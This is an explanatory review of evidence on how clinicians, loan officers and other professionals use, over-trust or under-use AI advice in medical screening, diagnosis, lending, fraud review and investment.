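Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They matter because a screening programme could find more cancers by detecting harmless ones while still missing dangerous ones. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The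 trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it only just did so.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that were found at screening, so with AI it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 75 would presumably have been found at a later screening, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused trouble, but finding them would still raise the sensitivity.

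A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm. Even on a cautious reading, the AI arrangement did about as well as two radiologists with a little over half the work. That is a good reason to adopt it where radiologists are scarce, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so. The trial did not test the marks separately from the sorting, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.

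### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most trials of language-model advice use written cases, but a large one at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, took place during real patient visits. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and no senior colleague to ask. A tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a murmur in an infant's heart. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the murmur on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

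Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a useful one.

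The officers' notes did improve. Reviewers who did not know which officers had the tool read 2,000 records, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher when the officer had it. The figure for treatment plans was similar. An earlier study of 39,849 visits to clinics in the same network found that clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But reviewers can judge only what an officer wrote down, and a tool that comments on notes will tend to produce fuller notes. In the trial, the groups did not differ in correct use of antibiotics or in treatment of high blood pressure. Some of the apparent improvement in decisions may therefore come from fuller notes.

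Better decisions might fail to show up in the main outcome for other reasons too. Many patients had infections that would have cleared up anyway. Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, so they had less room to improve than officers elsewhere. Officers in the same clinic could also talk to each other about cases, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths might take more than 100,000 patients.

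A clinic has to decide whether to use such a tool before the evidence is certain, but the costs are low. The researchers' central estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The language model cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so each failure avoided would cost $8 if that estimate is right. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost, though neither figure includes installing and maintaining the software.

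The trial also produced unusually good evidence on how far officers relied on the system's advice. A red signal meant that the model had flagged something in the officer's notes as wrong or harmful, so it marked a disagreement between user and system. Experts reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red signals and rated 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

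By that measure, the main fault was under-reliance. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, an officer who followed every red signal would have acted on 918 that were sound and about 42 that were doubtful. Officers may have had good reasons that they never typed and the experts could not have known, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, but these are unlikely to explain most of the 716 choices that the experts considered unjustified. An override log alone would have recorded that officers rejected the advice outright less than a quarter of the time, which could be mistaken for healthy independence.

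### Trained physicians and planted errors

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice point to the opposite fault. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and all had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

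Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right about 62% of the time on the three with wrong advice. Many physicians therefore resisted the wrong advice or never saw it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

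The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference may reflect both harm from bad advice and the loss of help that the other group received. Without knowing how the physicians would have done alone, nobody can work out how often advice can be wrong before it does more harm than good.

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing trouble. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for instance tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. By these figures, the advice does net harm once the bias affects more than about a fifth of cases.

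The researchers also tested whether explanations would expose the bias. These were coloured overlays showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, and in the biased versions they highlighted irrelevant areas. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, and the difference could be due to chance. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and likewise found that explanations can make clinicians trust incorrect recommendations too much.

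Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any wrong information would lower physicians' scores. This seems right. A laboratory report with another patient's results would also mislead a careful doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that physicians are too ready to believe a machine, a trial would have to present the same errors in another form, such as a colleague's opinion, and find that fewer physicians accepted them. The result still matters, because a wrong diagnosis harms patients whatever the psychology behind it, and the experiment does show that 20 hours of training doesn't guarantee that physicians will catch plausible errors.

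Before deciding how physicians should use a model, Zwaan and colleagues also propose asking whether the physicians or the model is more accurate and how much their errors overlap. The answers give four zones. The table illustrates them with 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the more accurate party answers 90 correctly and the other 80. It shows the extreme cases, in which the errors overlap as much as possible or not at all.

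| More accurate | Errors | Disagreements | Model right in | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Overlap | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Model | Separate | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Physician | Overlap | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Physician | Separate | 30 | 10 | 100 |

When a physician and a model disagree, the more accurate one's answer should be the default. The less their errors overlap, the more they can gain from working together. If the model is more accurate and the errors overlap, the physician should follow it every time, and reviewing its answers is wasted work. If the errors are separate, following the model is still the sensible default, but the physician could catch ten of its mistakes. If the physician is more accurate and the errors are separate, she should mostly keep her own answer and use the model to look for things she has overlooked.

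Agreement between physician and model is also less reliable when their errors overlap. In the first row, they agree on 90 answers, ten of which are wrong. In the second, they agree on 70, and all are right. Experiments with planted errors can't show which zone a real model belongs in, because the researchers decided where the errors would fall.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested cues meant to help physicians recognise such errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings shown were averages from three language models of different families.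 Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the benefit. The case-by-case rating is the more plausible cause, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations to doubt. The effect may be smaller in practice. Researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. When errors arise naturally, models that learned from much of the same text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer. A hospital could check for this cheaply by running the three models on past errors of its own system and counting the green lights.

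### When the model does better alone

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that performs better than they do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians were given up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

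The simplest explanation is that physicians ignored good advice, but how they asked for it may have mattered as much. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts and pasted in the whole case. The physicians got no training, and about half had never used the model, had used it only once, or used it less than monthly. The model's 92% score also came from only three runs on six cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

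Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the second explanation with the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after seeing it. The score with ordinary reference sources was 75%. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it. Much of the gap in the earlier trial therefore seems to have come from how physicians and the model worked together, which a hospital can change.

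The 75% is the score of the second group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice. Advice also did some harm, since scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of its cases, though they rose in 36%.

The model's opinion was also less independent when the physician went first. In a sample of cases, its supposedly separate analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Physicians had pasted in their answers with the case, and the model apparently drew on them. In terms of the four zones, this moves the pair towards overlapping errors, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A system that asks for the physician's view first should hide it from the model until the model has finished its own analysis.

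Newer systems have widened the gap between models and physicians. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which has language models play a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the system, the doctor or the system starts with a short case summary. Another model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request.

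IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple instruction scored 78.9% on the hard cases. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 per case to about $5,400.

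No physician in the comparison received the system's advice, so the study did not measure reliance. But the scores do limit how often a physician would be right to reject that advice. If the system is right in 83.2% of the hard cases and the physician in 36.1%, both must be right in at least 19.3%. The physician alone is therefore right in at most 16.8%, and at that maximum the system alone is right in 63.9%. This means that when only one of them is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time, however their errors overlap. The same calculation gives 73% for the emergency cases. A generalist who disagreed with the system on such a case would need a specific reason to prefer her own diagnosis.

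The hard cases exaggerate the difference between AI and medicine in practice. UA.News notes that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and the comparison included neither.

### What written cases leave out

All of these comparisons give the model a case that somebody has already written up. The Kenyan officer had to hear the murmur before any software could reason about it, but a written case would already report it. Whoever writes the case also decides which of a patient's complaints are worth recording, which is often the hardest part of the diagnosis. Goh and colleagues' cases came from real patients, but they included the history, examination and test results, and the researchers left out very rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses.

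Microsoft's gatekeeper restores part of the work of diagnosis by making the doctor choose what to ask. But it answers in clear prose, whereas a patient may misunderstand the question or not mention their drinking. When the file doesn't contain an answer, the gatekeeper may make one up, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. The emergency cases were also selected to include only patients whom the hospital admitted with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and to exclude those who went straight to intensive care. Most people who come to an emergency department go home, and a large part of the job is recognising who can. A system that is good at finding disease in patients who have it could still order too many tests for those who don't.

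The diagnoses used to score the systems are themselves uncertain. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the other records are wrong as often, nearly a fifth of the diagnoses are doubtful, and a difference of a few points between two systems means very little. A gap of 33 points is much too large for these errors to explain.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, and in one case correctly suspected that lupus, an immune disease, was causing a patient's heart trouble. These records are messier than a prepared case, but doctors and nurses had still collected the information in them, and the model's answers did not affect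 anyone's treatment.

Simulations also leave out what happens after the diagnosis. A diagnosis helps only if the treatment is available, the patient takes it, and somebody notices if it isn't working. That is one reason to take Penda's modest results more seriously than the large ones from simulations, even though Penda used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Tests with patients are under way. According to Inc. Russia, Google published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 in which its diagnostic system AMIE took part in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare its system's recommendations with doctors' decisions on the same patients.

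### Loss of skill

Clinicians who come to depend on good advice may get worse at working without it. They would then be less able to notice when the system is wrong, or to manage when it is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible polyps helps them at first. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058.

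*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres began using it routinely. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. Omer Ahmad, a specialist at University College London who was not involved in the study, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a comment quoted by Scimex.

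A drop of six points is large, but with these numbers the true drop could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The study did not assign patients at random, so staff may have used the software for the patients they were most worried about, leaving fewer adenomas to find in those they examined without it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, which would correct for only part of such a difference. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, which makes a purely local cause unlikely, but that the size of the fall varied greatly.

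Other figures from the study suggest that doctors did not miss more of the dangerous growths. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced ones rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Multiplying these averages by the share of patients who had any adenoma gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. Doctors also found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after. The numbers are small, but they fit a loss of skill, if there was one, that mostly affected the detection of less advanced growths.

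A Norwegian trial has since found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With software | After removal |
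|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, their overall detection rate was still higher than at the start, mostly because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the beginning did most of the later examinations. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the researchers found no significant change from the start, so the doctors had apparently neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it.

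This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the software was absent for everyone in the last phase and staff couldn't choose which patients went without it. It still isn't conclusive. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which are among those the software helps most to find, so it could have missed a loss of skill in spotting them. And since the software didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to depend on it.

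A firmer answer would require randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for a year or more, then comparing how both groups perform without it. Until then, a department can protect itself by doing a random share of examinations without the software and tracking each doctor's detection rate in them. The department would need to be patient, because the rate for a doctor who performs 100 such examinations a year could move from 28% to 22% by chance alone.

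## Lending and other financial advice

Lenders can measure the financial value of their staff's judgment more easily than hospitals can, because repayments show within a year or two what a loan earned. Researchers have used repayment records to compare loan officers with software, with conflicting results. In some studies, officers earn more than the software would have earned alone, while in others the lender does better without them.

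### One loan, from application to decision

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. From 2016 to 2020 its loan officers made every decision, and from 2021 to mid-2023 an AI system decided alone. The company then hired experienced officers to make the final decision with the system's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so the system could no longer make up for high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader range of borrowers, and interviews might reveal things about them that the data did not.

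Suppose a shop owner applies for a loan through the company's app. A customer officer in her province helps her with the form and collects her accounts. The AI system combines these with more than 20,000 variables from the national credit registry, data vendors and records of consumer spending. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term.

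The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer at headquarters, who talks online with the shop owner and the customer officer for about half an hour. The loan officer decides the case, sets the terms and has to write down the reasons.

Officers changed the advice a great deal. On the loans they approved in 2024, they set an average credit limit of 161,846 yuan, where the system had suggested 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and set a loan term of 25 months instead of 17. The system had recommended refusing 61% of these loans.

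To find out what the changes were worth, Chen and colleagues compared each loan's actual profit with an estimate of what it would have earned on the system's terms. In their worked example, the system suggested a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000. The repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, exceeded that sum by 5,933 yuan. Since the system's limit was half as high, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much, which at 15.8% would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference as a share of the money lent:

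$$\text{added profit} = \frac{5{,}933 - 3{,}491}{100{,}000} = 2.44\%$$

Over 18,490 loans, the profit added by loan officers averaged 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. Mean profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the system's terms. But officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

The positive average is the least reliable of these results. Officers set limits 27% higher than the system's but earned only 9% more, so they seem to have gained by lending more money at a lower return. This appears as a gain because the calculation discounts repayments at the rate banks charge one another, but a small lender probably pays more than that to borrow.

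The calculation also assumes borrowers would have repaid equally well on the system's terms. Where the system recommended refusal, the calculation assumes the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, but with the actual borrower's repayment record. It therefore leaves out any benefit from turning away people who later paid late or not at all. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because the company nearly always recovers the principal, if necessary by contacting relatives or suing. Still, about 16% of the borrowers were at some point more than ten days late.

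The data include only approved loans because privacy law stops the company from keeping refused applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their comparison, because officers rarely refuse anyone the system would accept, so the missing cases are ones that both refused. However, nobody can calculate the reliance level without those cases. Officers overrode the system's refusal in 61% of the loans they approved, but the number of its refusals they followed is unknown.

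### When officers' changes paid off

*Soft information* is knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as what an officer learns in an interview. The officers' written reasons include some of it. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another wrote that a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within two months. The table shows how much higher or lower the added profit was on loans with each feature, in percentage points of the money lent.

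| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
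| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the system had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
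| Decision just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Chen and colleagues treat a borrower's loans elsewhere and repeated requests for documents as signs of algorithm aversion. They reason that the system is better than officers at handling complicated debts, so an officer who changes its advice on them must distrust it. One officer did say that ten years of experience gave the officers better judgment than the model. But the result for loans elsewhere might show only that officers handle complicated debts badly, whatever they think of the software. Asking for a document again can also be a sensible check for stale data, and the effect of these requests was no longer clear once the researchers included all twelve features in one calculation. That calculation explained only about 3% of the variation in added profit, so a manager could not use it to predict which changes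 would increase profit.

The last two columns of the table differ partly because of a new pay rule. Until mid-2024, loan quality was not an explicit part of the officers' evaluations, while a screen in the meeting room showed how many loans each officer had processed. From July 1, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans and the default rate of those approved in the previous 12 months. After the change, the loss on loans to borrowers from the officer's own province shrank by four-fifths, and comments on business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains.

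Other problems got worse. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues lost more, and so did those who decided in the busiest hours, perhaps because people held responsible for defaults examine each case more closely and tire sooner. At about the same time, the company also separated the lending department from the one that finds borrowers, and no officers stayed on the old pay rule for comparison, so the new rule may explain only part of the change.

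### What the officer knows and the model does not

An experiment that randomly assigns who may depart from the advice gives better evidence of what discretion is worth. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports one with 428 firms that supplied goods on credit to nearly 500,000 customers. Every firm used the same software, which provided a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, about half the firms also received a slider for raising or lowering the limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information".

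Firms with the slider departed from the recommendations by 18% more than the other firms did. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that went overdue fell by 13% more than it did at the other firms.

The benefit came almost entirely from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones on social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. The software apparently had enough information about these customers already. Where it had little, suppliers could add what they knew from dealing with the customer. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the advice to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, not people with software.

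A local presence seems to help in mortgage lending too. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2026 study by Jiang, Lee and Maingi in which working with a local loan officer raised the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. The additional borrowers did not appear riskier.

Officers have no such advantage with recorded data. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examined more than 30,000 loans by a Chinese lender that had no scoring software at the time. The interest rate was practically fixed, so officers mainly decided how much to lend. Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then simulated using it on the others to give larger loans to the borrowers most likely to repay. The lender's simulated profit rose by at least 38%. In the model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, while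 individual officers used between 25 and 56.

Officers also overreacted to striking figures. Very bad accounting figures appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not. By Bayes' rule, such a figure should multiply the odds of default by about 1.8, but officers cut the loans by more than the risk justified. But they also collected more soft information about these borrowers, mainly by telephone. The part of their decisions that the recorded data could not explain also predicted repayment, so the calls were worth making. This lender would probably have done best to use the model to weigh the records and have officers telephone borrowers.

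Loan officers can sometimes improve on a model that outperforms them, even when both have the same records, if they can see where its reasoning fails. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluation, varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the experiment varied the display of reasons, although the article itself says that evaluators were encouraged to question the advice. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the reasons helped evaluators pick the right cases to disagree on, especially those in which the reasons contradicted one another, without making them disagree much more often.

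Lu and Yingjie Zhang ran a separate experiment with a microlending company, in which officers saw either 12 facts about each applicant or about 70, including online shopping and phone use. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Officers, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Officers with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
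| AI alone with the larger set | 5.2% |
| Officers with the larger set, the AI's advice and its reasons | 3.1% |

*1 + 1 > 2?* reports that loan officers did not improve on the AI's performance when they had only the additional facts or only the AI's reasons. With both, they noticed facts that could correct its mistakes. They also reduced a bias against women, which arose because the AI treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness. However, a default rate does not measure how many good applicants a lender turned away, so a rate of 3.1% is not necessarily more profitable than one of 5.2%.

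### What the officer is paid for

The clearest evidence of software outperforming people comes from car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied one of the ten largest American car lenders, which randomly assigned about two million applications to underwriters or an automated system. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default, with interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. The underwriters worked without the system's advice, so the experiment tested replacing people with software, not how well people use its advice.

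These loans came through more than 4,000 dealerships, where lenders bid against each other. The underwriters probably had little soft information about the buyers, and they had a reason to offer low rates, because a high rate could lose the loan to another lender. This incentive showed in how they handled the lender's rule that lending a risky borrower more than 125% of the car's value required special approval and a higher interest rate. Underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that limit and charged them less than the system did. After three years, the system's loans in this band had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, and its profit advantage was 28%, nearly three times the overall figure.

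Incentives are only part of the explanation. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters matched the system on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complicated ones. In Zhejiang, too, officers did worst with borrowers who had several debts. Software has the advantage when records are complex, although lenders often give complexity as their reason for keeping a person involved.

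Paying loan officers by volume also affects what information they seek. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent. Costello and colleagues report that these officers disregarded soft information and relied more on recorded data, and that their loans performed worse. An auditor might have taken the closer agreement between the officers' decisions and the data as a sign of discipline.

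Sometimes the officer has a legitimate aim that the model leaves out. In the slider experiment, firms with more discretion gave more credit to customers whom several suppliers were competing for, and these customers then paid later. Their orders also rose by 68% more than those of the other firms. That figure is surprisingly large for two months in which total credit did not change, but it makes sense that a supplier may accept late payment to win a sale. The software predicted only whether customers would pay on time, and judging those overrides by payment alone would make them look like mistakes.

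Loan officers may do better to follow the software's advice more often when they have neither special knowledge nor a good reason to depart from it. *Gender and Credit Risk*, by Reynal-Querol and Montalvo, examined almost half a million bank loans and found that female officers followed the software's recommendations more often than male officers did. Their loans were also about 15% less likely to fall behind than men's loans with the same risk score. The officers decided for themselves when to follow the software, so some other difference between them could explain the result. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

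Some banks allow discretion only in unclear cases. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study by a Berlin research institute, describes German banks that use a traffic-light system, in which green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a colleague processed the case by hand. Their income was only temporarily low, which a person could see at once. But a case like theirs that gets a red light reaches an analyst only if someone at the front desk thinks to ask. A lender can guard against this by listing temporary changes in income among the reasons for a manual review.

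### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Because fraud and money laundering are rare, most alerts about them are false. With card fraud, the bank can text the customer and often learns the truth within minutes. With money laundering, the bank must not warn the customer, and it seldom learns whether a report it filed was right. Reviewers of money laundering alerts therefore get almost no feedback to help them learn which ones to doubt.

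The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, the authorities followed up about 4% of reports. The other reports can still be useful, because investigators also search old ones, but a reviewer could work for months without hearing that an alert had mattered.

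A bank can reduce its reviewers' workload by raising the alert threshold, but this is safe only if someone checks the transactions below it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 for limiting the number of alerts to what its staff could handle. The bank's employees had sampled transactions below the threshold and found that 30% to 80% of them called for a report. The bank then ended the sampling instead of lowering the threshold, so even reviewers who judged every alert correctly would have missed such cases.

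Fear of blame, by contrast, encourages reviewers to report too much. A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert may have to explain it to a regulator years later, while an unnecessary report has almost no consequences for her. Előd Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), shows that higher fines for missed laundering can lead banks to report so much that the reports lose their value to investigators. A manager who wants fewer needless reports should therefore protect reviewers who close an alert for a sound, recorded reason. Daily targets for closing alerts would instead encourage reviewers to close alerts they should report.

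Better data may help more than faster reviewing. A launderer who moves money through five banks can look harmless at each of them. In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements tested software that analysed payments across a whole simulated payment system. It helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts than they would have found with their own data alone. The transactions were synthetic, so the gain could be smaller with real criminals, and the software still needed feedback from investigators to improve.

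### Investment advice

An automated adviser typically asks about a client's age, savings and tolerance for losses, then proposes a mix of funds. Clients cannot judge such advice by its returns. Suppose the advice earns an average of one percentage point a year more than the alternative, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. After $T$ years, the standard error of the average difference is $10/\sqrt{T}$ points, so a client would need 400 years of returns before the one-point advantage was twice the standard error.

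Costs and diversification are much easier to check. At a return of 5% a year, $10,000 grows to about $43,200 in 30 years. If fees take one percentage point of that return, it grows to about $32,400, a quarter less. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied clients of an Indian brokerage who adopted a tool that proposed a portfolio. Clients who had held only a few shares diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile, but those who were already well diversified gained little.

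Clients can be more willing to follow advice of the same quality when a human adviser is involved. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments. They were better off as a result. They followed it more closely because the banker's presence made it more appealing, not because they thought the banker had improved it. A banker's presence would presumably make bad advice more appealing too.

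Language models will answer questions about investments without first asking the user to fill in a questionnaire. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) compared portfolios suggested by language models with a broad index fund. The suggested portfolios were more concentrated in particular countries and industries, leaned towards recently popular shares and cost more. Instructing the models to avoid these biases helped only in part. A user can still ask a model what a fund charges or how two funds overlap, because they can check the answer in the funds' documents. The model's choice of shares deserves much less trust. Impressive results on past prices are weak evidence that a model can pick shares, because it may have learned from text written after those prices were known.

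### When many firms follow similar models

If thousands of investors use the same few models to decide what to buy, their errors no longer cancel out. Individual users can't see this problem, because advice that is sensible for one firm can be dangerous when all its competitors receive it too. In August 2007, many hedge funds held similar shares because they used similar statistical models. When some of them began to sell, prices moved against the rest, and their models then produced sell signals too. Several funds lost heavily within days, although the market as a whole hardly moved.

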